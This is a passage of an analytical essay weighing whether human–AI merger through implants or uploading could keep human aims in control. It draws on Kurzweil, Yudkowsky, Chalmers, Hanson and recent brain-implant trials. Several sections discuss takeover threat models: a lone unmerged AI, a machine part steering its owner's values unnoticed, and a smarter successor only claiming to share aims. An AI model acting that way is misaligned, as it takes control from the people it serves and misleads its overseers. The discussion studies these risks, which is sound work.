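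Brains are also hard to enhance safely. Yudkowsky writes that the human brain "is not end-user-modifiable," since its parts evolved to work within narrow limits. A change in the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. He expects the danger of insanity to grow as enhancements take someone further from the natural design. He also asks how much damage a malicious augmented person could do, and suggests that they might be creative enough to build their own self-improving AI.

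Slow testing might hold augmented humans back more than slow thinking does. Suppose each attempt at an improvement makes an AI or an implant patient's mind 1 per cent better. AI developers can make an attempt every day, but implant designers have to watch their patients for side effects and can make only one a year. After a year the AI would be about 38 times better and the patients 1 per cent better. Real gains would not stay constant, and some changes to an AI take months of training. Still, the designers would need far larger gains per attempt to make up for having so few.

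In principle, people could have an intelligence explosion too. A commenter on *SRG 4*, a reading group's post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine". Another thought this version worked about as well as the original, with the same caveats. A third pointed out that someone far cleverer than any living human would still lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. An AI could avoid this limit by making a copy of itself for each field.

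Uploads, which Sotala's paper covers along with AI, would escape much of this objection because they are software too. Their owners could copy them, back them up and try out changes. But an upload would inherit the brain's tangled design, so its editors would be working on a program that nobody wrote or fully understands. Each failed test would also involve something that might be a person.

People who keep their own brains could still upgrade the machine half freely, but all the improvement would then take place in that half.

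### When almost nothing biological is left

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought merging was pointless because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be negligible. The hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI, so anyone who fears AI built from scratch would have just as much reason to fear the hybrid. People who only want its abilities could build a pure AI instead.

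Kurzweil accepts the arithmetic, and in his 2001 reply to Hawking he already wrote that brains full of nanobots would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades". He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's point that a hybrid brain would ultimately be 99.999…% nonbiological, and added that the biological portion "becomes pretty trivial". If the machine part doubles every year, as Kurzweil assumes, it would pass 99.999 per cent of the total about 17 years after the two parts were equal.

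So Kurzweil, the main advocate of merger, and one of its bluntest critics agree that the biological brain would eventually matter very little. This doesn't trouble Kurzweil, because he counts the machine part as human too. It is less comforting to readers who hoped merger would let people like themselves keep up indefinitely, because on his own account merger only postpones the day when biological thinking stops mattering.

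The defenders' best answer is that the brain could do very little of the processing and still be in control. A thermostat uses a tiny fraction of the energy in a heating system but controls when the boiler runs. In the same way, a brain that did a thousandth of one per cent of the thinking might decide what the rest was for. But the thermostat stays in control because the boiler can't plan. If the machine part of a hybrid had goals of its own and understood the brain much better than the brain understood it, the brain might lose control. The design of the machine part also matters, because an extension that imitates the brain's structure and grows into it gradually might leave the person much more recognizable than an AI module built very differently from the brain.

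Moravec was an early advocate of uploading, but he doubted that even uploads could compete with AI built from scratch. In an essay from the early 1990s, he imagined a world made entirely of software, where native AIs move about easily. A human mind there would need a simulated body and familiar surroundings, and someone would have to pay for the computing. Moravec compared it to a person in a heavy diving suit among dolphins. The upload could save money by discarding the simulated body, then its senses, and then the habits of thought that depended on those senses, but it would become competitive only by becoming very unlike a human.

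If Yudkowsky is right about the order of events, uploads would also arrive after AI and have to enter an economy that AIs had already filled. A defender can reply that uploads needn't be the most efficient minds to survive. Many people today get by on pensions, property and legal rights without being the best at anything. Uploads could do the same as long as someone strong enough to restrain the AIs enforced those rights.

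### Why put the computer inside the head?

Bostrom raises a more practical doubt about whether healthy people would gain much from an implant. According to *SRG 4*, he thinks implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence because they carry substantial health risks and the brain's existing ways of getting information in and out are hard to compete with. He also thinks the brain probably has other bottlenecks, so a faster connection would not make it think much faster.

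Someone who wants an implant for perfect recall or instant arithmetic could look things up on a screen or use a calculator instead, without brain surgery. The eye already takes in information quickly, and a large part of the brain is devoted to interpreting it. No implant tried in a person comes near the eye's capacity. Even if one did, its owner would still have to understand the information, just as a student struggling with a textbook is usually limited by understanding rather than by reading speed.

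Bostrom also thinks that nobody could simply download knowledge from one brain into another. Computers can exchange files because they store them in standard formats, but each brain represents concepts in its own way. Before an implant could put the concept of a mortgage into your brain, someone would have to work out how your brain represents related concepts like money and debt. If he is right, the closer link that Kurzweil expects wouldn't by itself let anyone load French into a brain, because someone would still have to translate it into that brain's own representations.

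Supporters of implants can answer that the risks will fall, as they have for other kinds of surgery, and Kurzweil's nanobots are supposed to need no surgery. They can also point out that people read a page much faster than they can type one, so a device that sent their intentions directly to a computer might save significant time. This is probably the most promising use of an implant in a healthy person. But typing is rarely what takes longest when someone writes a difficult page, and the device wouldn't speed up the rest of the work.

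In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asks whether humans and AIs will merge and answers "not by default", the answer he feels most confident about in the essay. He starts from history, noting that people have not merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops in thousands of years of invention. A lack of technology does not always explain this, since surgeons could already put a gun in somebody's arm, but he argues that doing so would be a terrible idea.

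He then distinguishes merging with an AI from having an interface to one. Someone with a calculator in their head could think "add 7 + 5" and get the answer, which is not much better than holding the calculator. Merging with an AI would mean rewiring every section of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still that person's. Alexander expects the result to be worse than an AI alone by the time merging becomes possible. He cites chess, where he says human partners stopped adding anything to the best programs after about ten years. He thinks a few eccentric rich people may merge with AI in the far future and be slightly less far behind it than everyone else.

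Alexander's historical claim is too strong, because people do put tools in their bodies when a part of the body fails. Pacemakers and cochlear implants are routine. But these devices restore something the patient has lost, and healthy people don't seek them out. The tools Alexander lists stay outside the body because their owners want to put them down, lend them or replace them with a better model. The need for replacement applies especially to AI, since a new model can be out of date within months and people wouldn't want brain surgery that often. The software in an implant could be replaceable, but then most of the AI might as well run somewhere else, and the owner would again be using it through an interface.

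### How long people would have

Many of these objections would be much weaker in a soft takeoff, which defenders of the merger claim hope for. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection, Yudkowsky explains why slow progress in AI research is poor evidence that a soft takeoff will happen. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942.

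The team piled up graphite and uranium by hand, one layer at a time. The reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. On 2 December Fermi had the last control rod withdrawn far enough for k to reach 1.0006, and the neutron intensity began to double every two minutes. Without the few neutrons that come out about ten seconds late, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The physicists had worked steadily for a long time, and an onlooker could not have predicted from their pace how fast the finished pile would react.

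Yudkowsky applies the same number, k, to AI that improves itself. The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, and takes off if it leads to slightly more than one. In the interview with Horgan, he gives some evidence that returns don't run out near the human level. Chess programs did not stop improving there, and John von Neumann's head was not vastly larger than anyone else's. But he admits that nobody has a graph of progress towards the threshold or knows where it lies. The reactor example shows that a sudden takeoff can follow slow research, but not whether AI has a k above 1.

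If a person has to approve each change to an AI, the process can't move much faster than people do. This requirement slows AI development much as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain reaction, making it easier to control. Laboratories racing their competitors would be tempted to remove the delay, even though a cautious laboratory would value it.

Given this uncertainty, Yudkowsky prefers plans that don't end in disaster if his guess about speed is wrong. Work on safe AI would still be useful if progress were slow, but a plan that relied on merger would fail if progress were fast. This is a good reason not to rely on merger alone, but it doesn't count against also working on interfaces, unless that work takes talent or money away from safety research.

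Defenders of the merger claim can also hope that AI itself will speed up work on the interface. An AI that could design better electrodes, or Kurzweil's nanobots, might shorten decades of work to a few years. This is quite plausible, but a separate AI would have to become extremely good at science before the merger, and people would have to trust it to design a device for their own brains. It also could not speed up every step, because finding out what an implant does to a brain over ten years requires someone to live with it for ten years.

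The nanotechnology needed to put nanobots in the brain might also speed up AI built from scratch. Yudkowsky warns that tiny, extremely powerful computers would be among the first and easiest products of molecular nanotechnology, and that better hardware reduces the understanding people need to build an AI. If people could make nanobots for the brain, somebody might therefore also be able to produce a dangerous AI by brute force.

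Altman now backs both routes, AI built from scratch at OpenAI and brain interfaces at Merge Labs. If the critics are right about which route will succeed first, OpenAI will reach its goal long before Merge Labs does.

Finally, people already own the factories and land and control the armies and courts, so a newly built AI would start with only what its owners gave it. This advantage would matter most in a slow takeoff, but owners have reasons to give AI a great deal. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect firms to hand over one kind of job after another because machines will do it more cheaply, until intelligent machines make up most of the workforce. Armies face the same pressure. In 2000 the US Congress instructed the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. An air force could in theory have put that effort into improving its pilots instead.

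### One unmerged AI

Even if most people merged with AI in time, a single AI built from scratch and outside their control might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing risk by whether they need the cooperation of everybody, a majority, or only one group that gets things right. Merger as a protection for humanity needs a majority, and Yudkowsky argues that such plans work only if one defector can't do worldwide damage. He says that this depends on the technology and that people can't decide it.

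He also argues that AIs whose designers deliberately limit them to a fixed level of ability make no difference to the outcome if they can neither defeat unlimited AIs nor prevent people from building them. Someone will eventually build an unlimited AI, just as someone who keeps dealing from a pack of cards will eventually deal the ace of clubs. The same would apply to merged people, however many there were, if their biological part limited them.

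In 2008 Yudkowsky also thought it hopeless to control the ingredients of AI. Governments can track plutonium, but computers were already in watches and dishwashers, and laptops would soon be as powerful as earlier supercomputers. That part of his case looks weaker now, because the most capable AI systems were trained in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Merged people who wanted to prevent a separate AI would at least know where to look first.

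Augmented humans might also be able to fight such an AI. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that a single AI could destroy humanity despite powerful defenders while nobody was powerful enough to stop people from building more such AIs. A large population of enhanced people might shift the balance towards the defenders. But Yudkowsky observes that attack has usually been easier than defence, with guns appearing centuries before bulletproof vests. A merged population would have to notice and respond to an attack at machine speed. Because Amdahl's law applies to defenders too, they would probably leave the fast part of the defence to their own AI systems, which they would need to be able to trust.

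## Whether a merged mind would keep human aims

Even if the critics are wrong about timing, and people merge with AI before any separate system gets far ahead of them, Kurzweil's conclusion still depends on his claim that human values will carry over because AI will be part of us. The most favorable case for that claim is a thought experiment in which a brain turns into a machine so gradually that its owner never notices.

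### Replacing a brain a little at a time

Moravec imagined the change as surgery, which *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, an online description, explains step by step. The patient sits awake while a robot surgeon with billions of microscopic fingers exposes the outermost brain cells. Sensors in the fingertips record what those cells do until a computer can simulate them. The surgeon then removes the cells, connects the simulation to the tissue underneath, and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on the computer. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec wrote that he considered such proposals real and highly desirable possibilities. He believed that superintelligent machines were certain to overtake people in every area, and that this was a way to keep up.

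Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, argues that a patient whose brain cells were gradually replaced with artificial parts would stay conscious. He assumes that each part does exactly what the old cells did, so the patient goes on talking and behaving as before. If consciousness vanished suddenly during the operation, one tiny part, perhaps a single neuron, would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded out, a patient halfway through might see only in black and white and yet sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both of these hard to believe. He admits that the argument fails if neurons do something no computer can, because then nobody could make the parts.

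Having the same kind of experiences as before would not be enough to show that the patient is the same person, since identical twins could have exactly the same kind of experiences and still be two people. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who has 1 per cent of his brain replaced each month. After one month he is surely still Dave, and the same seems true after each later month, up to month 100, when none of the biological brain remains. Anyone who thinks Dave has died has to say which 1 per cent killed him or, if the steps are smaller, which neuron, although everybody loses neurons all the time. They could reply that survival comes in degrees, so Dave dies gradually, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain might be gradually killing all of us.

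Chalmers is much less sure that a person would survive having their brain scanned and the copy run. If the scan left the original unharmed, most people would say that the original was Dave and should keep his house and friends. It is hard to see how destroying the original would make the copy Dave. Chalmers would happily choose gradual replacement but would hesitate before a destructive scan. Philosophers are also divided over a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

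The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), she argues against "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern of computation and survives wherever the pattern does. She attributes it to Kurzweil, Bostrom and many other transhumanists. Her example comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up as the android but climbs out of the scanner with his tumour, while somebody else begins his new life. Patternism implies that both are Jake, which can't be right, because they are two people. Schneider suggests that a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time, which only the man who left the scanner does.

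This is a strong objection to scanning and copying, but it doesn't apply to Moravec's patient, whose brain changes bit by bit in one place. Schneider has two other worries that do apply. If a person is essentially their living brain, replacing too much of it with microchips kills them, which she calls "brain drain" in Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*. If a person is essentially their memories and way of thinking, they can survive a change of material but perhaps not a radical enhancement. Schneider warns that too many changes may leave a different person, and that the one who chose the enhancements might never find out.

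The worry about enhancement matters most for the merger view because people who merge to keep up with AI want parts that do something the old ones couldn't. Chalmers's argument relies on every new part doing the same job as the old one, which would leave the person no more intelligent than before. He discusses enhancement only briefly, and thinks a person would survive even a complete change of mental design if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. He may be right about survival, but a long series of small changes can still leave the person with almost any aims, just as an adult of fifty may want nothing that they wanted at five.

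### Survival and safety are separate questions

The dispute about Dave may not matter much to someone worried about dangerous AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy are right that uploads could defend humanity without being the original people, because a defence depends on what the defenders do. Suppose a loyal engineer uploads herself to protect a power grid. If the upload has her skills and loyalties, it will protect the grid just as well whether she survived or died in the scanner.

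A person can also remain the same person while their aims change. A man who joins a violent sect is still the same man, but his neighbours have good reason to fear him. So a proof that people survive a merger would not show that merged people are safe to live with. Exact replacement raises little safety concern, but only because the thought experiment stipulates that the new mind does everything the old one would have done.

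Even an exact copy of a person would be only as safe as that person. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare choosing the first person to upload to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. They expect the upload to start with the donor's memories, personality and values, to change through its own experiences, and probably to become superintelligent. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who dislikes conflict, has long been content with life, and cares more about others' welfare than about power. They would exclude project staff and their relatives, who might feel pressured to volunteer.

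These are sensible criteria, but they describe how someone behaves among equals. No selection panel could observe how a candidate would behave as the most powerful mind on Earth. Feygin and colleagues think it highly probable that an immortal upload would at some point turn malicious, though they offer little argument for this. *3. Uploading*, a forum post, disputes the common assumption that humans, and therefore uploads, are automatically aligned with human values. Dictators have all been human, and human values include a strong preference for oneself and one's family.

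### Who would steer

Musk has a more hopeful answer for people who keep their brains and add a machine to them. The blogger Tim Urban interviewed him and explained it in *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (Wait But Why, 2017). His answer relies on a simplified picture of the brain in which an old limbic system produces hunger, fear and lust, and a newer cortex does the thinking. An implant would add a third layer by connecting the brain to a personal AI in the cloud. Musk expects this AI to relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system.

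The comparison is attractive because the cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system, yet spends a lot of its time satisfying the limbic system's urges. A hungry person may plan a shopping trip, drive to the shop and follow a complicated recipe, all to satisfy an urge that involves no understanding of these steps. Perhaps a superintelligent third layer would serve the whole human in the same way. Video Highlight's *Elon Musk*, a summary of a later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, attributes roughly this idea to Musk, with humans as a possible source of will or purpose for advanced AI.

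Musk thinks the success of a merger depends on the speed of the connection. People type with two thumbs, which he says is so slow for a fast AI that the AI would "just go by itself". He argues that a much faster link would make the AI feel like part of the person, and that billions of people with such links would collectively decide the future. Urban doubted that even a whole-brain interface would be enough, given how much faster computers think. Musk conceded that such an interface would not solve all problems but called it "directionally correct".

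But a faster link carries influence in both directions. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that AIs might become better at changing our values than we are at changing theirs. Mass media, they note, already spread ideals of rare body types that leave people unhappy with their own bodies. An AI connected directly to the brain could influence its owner far more than a magazine does, and the owner might not notice. Musk told Urban that the third layer's ideas would feel like the person's own, so that someone whose AI solved a problem would say "I got it". Urban found this hard to imagine and kept thinking of the AI as a voice in his head. A voice might be safer, because people can distrust it more easily than a wish that seems to be their own.

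The comparison with the limbic system is also less reassuring than it looks, because the cortex doesn't reliably act on limbic urges. People diet, take vows of celibacy and go on hunger strike. Even when the cortex does satisfy an urge, it may defeat the urge's original purpose. According to the summary of the Fridman interview, Musk observed that people put a great deal of thought into sex, often with no intention of having children. Evolution produced the desire because it led to offspring, but people used the cortex to invent contraception. A third layer could similarly keep its owner pleased with how things are going while the world moves in a direction they would have rejected.

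The cortex also has a stake in responding to hunger, because it dies if the body starves. An AI that runs in the cloud, however, would keep running after its owner died unless somebody designed it not to.

### A limit on consent

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) formally models part of this problem. Kitamura compares brain–computer interfaces with brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and asks which would let people compete with AI while still making their own decisions.

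Let Φ be the natural brain's capacity to process information, F the information that passes between brain and machine, and C the amount of processing that can go into genuine consent. Kitamura writes:

C = g(Φ, F), where g increases with both Φ and F

F ≤ Φ, because the brain can't exchange more information than it can handle

Therefore C ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The last line doesn't include the machine, so the limit on consent stays the same however powerful the machine becomes. Suppose, for example, that g adds its two inputs and the brain's capacity is 1, so C is at most 2. If the machine's capacity is 9, the whole system's capacity is 10, and consent can cover at most a fifth of what the system does. If the machine's capacity grows to 999, consent can cover at most one part in 500.

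In Kitamura's scenario, AI grows exponentially. It first overtakes the unaided brain, and later the most that a person with an interface can do within the limit on consent. After that, only people with organoids, or with both organoids and machines, can compete. The combination does best because it needs less added tissue for the same total capacity, and Kitamura assumes that adding more tissue puts the person's identity at greater risk.

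These results follow from Kitamura's assumptions, one of which is that any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid must take place in the user's brain. This excludes the machine from the start, so its capacity is not an input to g. Organoids are exempt from the limit only because Kitamura counts them as part of the brain and adds their capacity to Φ. Kurzweil, who thinks it arbitrary whether a device is inside or outside the body, would also count the machine, which would remove the limit. A stricter critic might refuse to count lab-grown tissue, and the limit would then apply to organoids too.

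Kitamura's model also defines the risk to identity as increasing with the amount of organoid tissue, so an interface with no organoid has zero risk by definition, however much it changes its owner. Schneider would not accept that conclusion, and neither would Warwick, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite for the possibility that people joined to machines would develop "cyborg values" unlike ordinary human ones.

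The model is therefore not evidence that interfaces will fail, but it shows how much depends on whether the machine counts as part of the person. If it doesn't, the person's authority stops growing at the limits of their brain, while the machine makes more and more of the decisions. Counting the machine as part of the person removes that limit, but then some of the person's "own" decisions come from a part that may have different aims from the brain it joined. By de Garis's and Kurzweil's calculations, the machine part would eventually make up nearly all of the merged mind.

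A defender of merging could say that consent needn't cover every step. Patients agree to operations without following each cut, and a merged person might likewise approve broad aims and leave the details to the machine part. Patients can do this safely because they have other grounds for trusting a surgeon, such as medical schools, courts and second opinions. A merged person who depended on the machine part to explain what it was doing would need a comparable outside check.

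### When the willing multiply

Nothing above requires more than one merged mind. With many of them, human aims could disappear even if nobody's aims ever changed.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considered a world in which people learn to upload themselves before anyone builds human-level AI. He argued that fast, cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Suppose 1,000 people upload themselves and only one is willing to make copies. If that upload and all its copies double in number every month, there are 1,024 of them after ten months, already a majority. After twenty months there are more than a million, making up 99.9 per cent of the population, even though all 1,000 originals may still believe exactly what they believed at the start.

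Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize how Hanson expects this to work. Employers will want copies of good workers, and some uploads will agree to be copied. Most of the population will soon be descended from these uploads, and so won't mind being copied, or being deleted if another copy remains. They will also have little interest in raising children in the traditional way. Hanson also expects that most uploads will value life even when it is hard or short, and that wages will fall while total wealth rises. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the pressure doesn't depend on employers, because nations, families and individuals could also gain an advantage by copying themselves.

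Carl Shulman, whose argument the survey also reports, goes further and expects groups of copies to do best if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the rest. Such a group could create vast numbers of minds when it had work for them and delete them when it didn't, which would be more efficient than keeping fewer minds alive for longer. Its members would have to believe that losing one copy is not death. Philosophers have not settled whether that is true, but in Shulman's scenario the belief would be profitable, so minds that held it would soon outnumber the others even if it were false.

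*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organization but eliminates what makes it worthwhile. Humour, love, literature and parenthood helped our ancestors, but they might be of no use to an upload competing for work. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Bostrom also speculates that people might hand over their skills one by one to external modules that are not conscious. An upload might start with bookkeeping, continue with languages and finish with judging other people's characters. Each step would make it more competitive, but by the end it might no longer be conscious.

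Chalmers's argument against fading consciousness doesn't apply to these modules, because it covers parts that duplicate what the old ones did, and people would buy these modules for doing the job differently and better. Uploads may not need to be conscious to defend humanity, but whether the world they defend is worth having depends a great deal on consciousness.

Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola considered how artificial connections could link several brains, much as nerve fibres link the two halves of one brain, and let the minds share and copy memories. If joined minds had large advantages over separate ones, most people might eventually stop being distinct individuals. Such a merger would make it difficult even to ask whether human aims had survived, because the aims we know belong to separate people who fall in love, compete and keep secrets.

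Theft could have the same effect as competition. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that anyone who seized the hardware running an upload could replace the upload with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker. With enough stolen personal information, the replacement could impersonate the victim, and the victim's friends might never notice.

All of this assumes fairly free competition, which laws could restrain. *3. Uploading* proposes that an original and all its copies share a single vote, so that nobody could win elections by duplicating themselves. That rule would not reduce the economic advantage of copying. Limiting the number of copies would address both the electoral and the economic problem, but the limit would need enforcement everywhere, since one country that ignored it could soon have most of the world's uploads.

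Hanson doesn't think different values are a reason for alarm. In the survey's account, he points out that older and younger generations have often had conflicting values, and compares this to a conflict between humans and AI. He proposes a legal framework that both sides have an interest in keeping. If AIs respected our property rights, as younger workers respect those of retired people, what they wanted would matter less. Sotala and Yampolskiy partly agree, saying it might not be a problem if a civilization of uploads enjoyed very different things from us.

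The point about generations is a good one. Many people in 1700 would have been horrified by their descendants' beliefs about religion and marriage, yet few of those descendants regard the change as a catastrophe. But every generation so far has had the same kind of brain and grown up among its elders, so the changes stayed within a human range and were usually slow. No generation has lost the capacity for enjoyment. In the example of the 1,000 uploads, the majority changed in ten months.

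The legal remedy has weaknesses too. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that much cleverer minds could respect people's property rights and still trick them out of their property through a series of bad bargains. Being useful doesn't protect people either if their work becomes worth less than the cost of their upkeep. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had pushed the value of a horse's work below the cost of its feed.

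Hanson's reply also doesn't support merger in particular, because it concerns AIs that were never human. If law and property would protect us from minds with different values, they would also protect us from well-behaved separate AI, and nobody would need an implant for that protection.

### Orthogonality inside the merger

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies to minds in general, including those that used to be people. A merged mind would therefore need something other than greater intelligence to keep its human aims.

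In exact replacement, copying preserves a person's aims, but the resulting mind is no more intelligent than the original person. To compete with a far more intelligent AI, the mind would have to change, and someone would have to make sure its aims survived each round of improvement. The problem of friendly AI, which Kurzweil thought nobody could guarantee to solve, would then apply to a person's own mind.

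Starting with a person has advantages. An upload already has human values, which nobody has managed to write down in full. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that an AI might learn what people want by inferring an upload's goals directly from its brain, with the upload correcting the AI's mistakes. A saved copy of an upload could also examine a later version and reject it if its aims had shifted.

A merged mind could check the aims of each improved version of itself only while the earlier version could understand the later one. With each improvement, the earlier version would find it harder to tell whether its successor still shared its aims or had only learned to say so. People would have the same difficulty with a separate AI more intelligent than they are.

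## Trials of brain implants

Several arguments for merger assume a link between brain and computer so fast and rich that people stop noticing it. By October 2026, only about a hundred people worldwide had received a brain-computer implant in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). The trials mostly recruit people who are paralysed or have lost their speech, and most of the devices only read signals from the brain.

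### From firing neurons to words on a screen

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse that an electrode very close to it can pick up. In most trials, surgeons put the electrodes in the motor cortex, the brain region that controls voluntary movement. After a spinal injury, this region usually still produces commands for the hand, though they no longer reach the muscles. A computer counts the pulses at each electrode many times a second and passes the counts to a decoder, a program that translates them into movements or letters.

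The decoder has to learn from the user's attempts. Researchers ask the person to try to move a hand to the right, then to the left, and so on, while the computer records the firing. Some electrodes pick up more pulses during attempts to move right, others during attempts to move up. A simple decoder for a cursor gives each electrode a weight and adds up the results:

speed to the right = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

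Here f₁ is how far the firing rate at the first electrode is above its usual level, and w₁ is the weight the decoder learned for that electrode. Suppose two electrodes have weights of 2 and −1. If the first fires 5 pulses per second above its usual rate and the other fires 1 above, the cursor moves right at a speed of 9. Another set of weights controls movement up and down. Newer decoders use neural networks instead of a weighted sum, but they still learn from attempts in which the researchers know the intended movement.

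In a trial published in March 2026, participants typed by attempting 30 finger movements, each of which stood for a key on a virtual keyboard, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. The decoder estimates the probability that the person meant each key, and a language model combines those estimates with what people usually write. Suppose somebody is typing "I parked the car", and the decoder gives the last letter a 60 per cent chance of being a "t" and a 40 per cent chance of being an "r". If "car" is 50 times as likely as "cat" after "I parked the", the odds in favour of "car" are 0.4 × 50 to 0.6, or about 33 to 1, so the system prints "car".

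The correction removes many errors, but it would also interfere when someone meant an unusual phrase such as "parked the cat". Some of the accuracy in these trials comes from the computer's model of English rather than from the brain signals.

### Speed, errors and injuries

Researchers often measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Three people with paralysis reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second in a 2017 Stanford study, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In 2021 a paralysed man imagined writing letters by hand, and a decoder turned his attempts into text at 90 characters a minute.

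Decoding attempted speech turned out to be faster. In 2023 researchers decoded a woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute (Stanford University, *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*). With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, their system got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reduced the error rate to about one word in forty for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He communicated at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation.

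The 2026 typing trial had two participants. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the participant who reached that speed had a spinal cord injury and could still talk. The other had ALS, couldn't talk, and typed more slowly. Both used the device where they lived, and calibrating it took as few as 30 sentences, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). This is a large gain for somebody who can't speak or move, but a healthy person types faster on a phone.

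BrainGate, a group of universities and hospitals that has tested implants since 2004, runs the trial. In 2023 it published safety data on 14 participants, who had lived with their implants for a combined total of more than 12,000 days. It reported 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious, but no infections inside the skull and no deaths caused by the device. The most common problem was irritated skin around the socket where the cable leaves the head.

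*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews the evidence on several designs, including electrodes that penetrate the brain, electrodes that lie on its surface and devices that sit in a blood vessel. The reported harms include neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, changes in the device's materials, and the loss of functions that participants have come to depend on. For example, a person who speaks through an implant may lose their voice again if it fails. The patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu doesn't think any of the designs should be considered generally safe yet.

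A patient who can't communicate may reasonably accept those risks, but a healthy person has much less to gain. Will Biederman, who designed a chip that Neuralink licensed for its early devices, told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. He now runs a company developing a wearable alternative.

### Neuralink

Musk's company put its first implant in a person, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. A robot inserts thin, flexible threads containing electrodes into the brain, and a wireless unit in the skull transmits the signals. Within weeks, some of the threads had pulled out of Arbaugh's brain, and engineers had to change the software to restore his control of the cursor. Musk said that only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working. The figure for the second recipient was 39 per cent.

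Neuralink counted 21 participants in January 2026 and "30+" on 25 November, when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a trial called LINK. The implant is still experimental, and LINK is a pivotal trial, meant to produce the evidence for deciding whether a company may sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS may be eligible, but that the company did not announce how many people would take part or how long the trial would last.

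Most of the published performance figures come from Neuralink itself. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects them, reports that several participants controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, the normal range for a healthy person with a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Others typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink also claims to have recorded no serious device-related adverse events. These results are impressive if they hold up, but "up to" figures describe the best performances, and Neuralink has an obvious interest in choosing them.

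The cursor result suggests that an implant can match a hand on a task that hands do well. A result far beyond what a hand can do would be more relevant to the merger view. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would exceed the world record by orders of magnitude in the coming years, but so far it hasn't.

Participants have now recorded more than 50,000 hours of brain activity, which engineers use to train better decoders. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which engineers took a model trained on one participant and used it for another, keeping 99 per cent of its weights fixed. It worked better than the second participant's existing decoder. This result is only slight evidence against Bostrom's doubt about moving knowledge between brains, because he was writing about concepts and the experiment involved cursor control.

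A participant in VOICE, Neuralink's trial for people with severe speech impairments, used his brain implant to give commands to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. He also phoned his wife and spoke to her in a synthetic voice. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), these systems are prototypes tested with one person, and Neuralink has published no detailed figures for their speed or reliability. The participant sends Grok instructions through the implant, as other users do with a keyboard, and Grok does the work separately.

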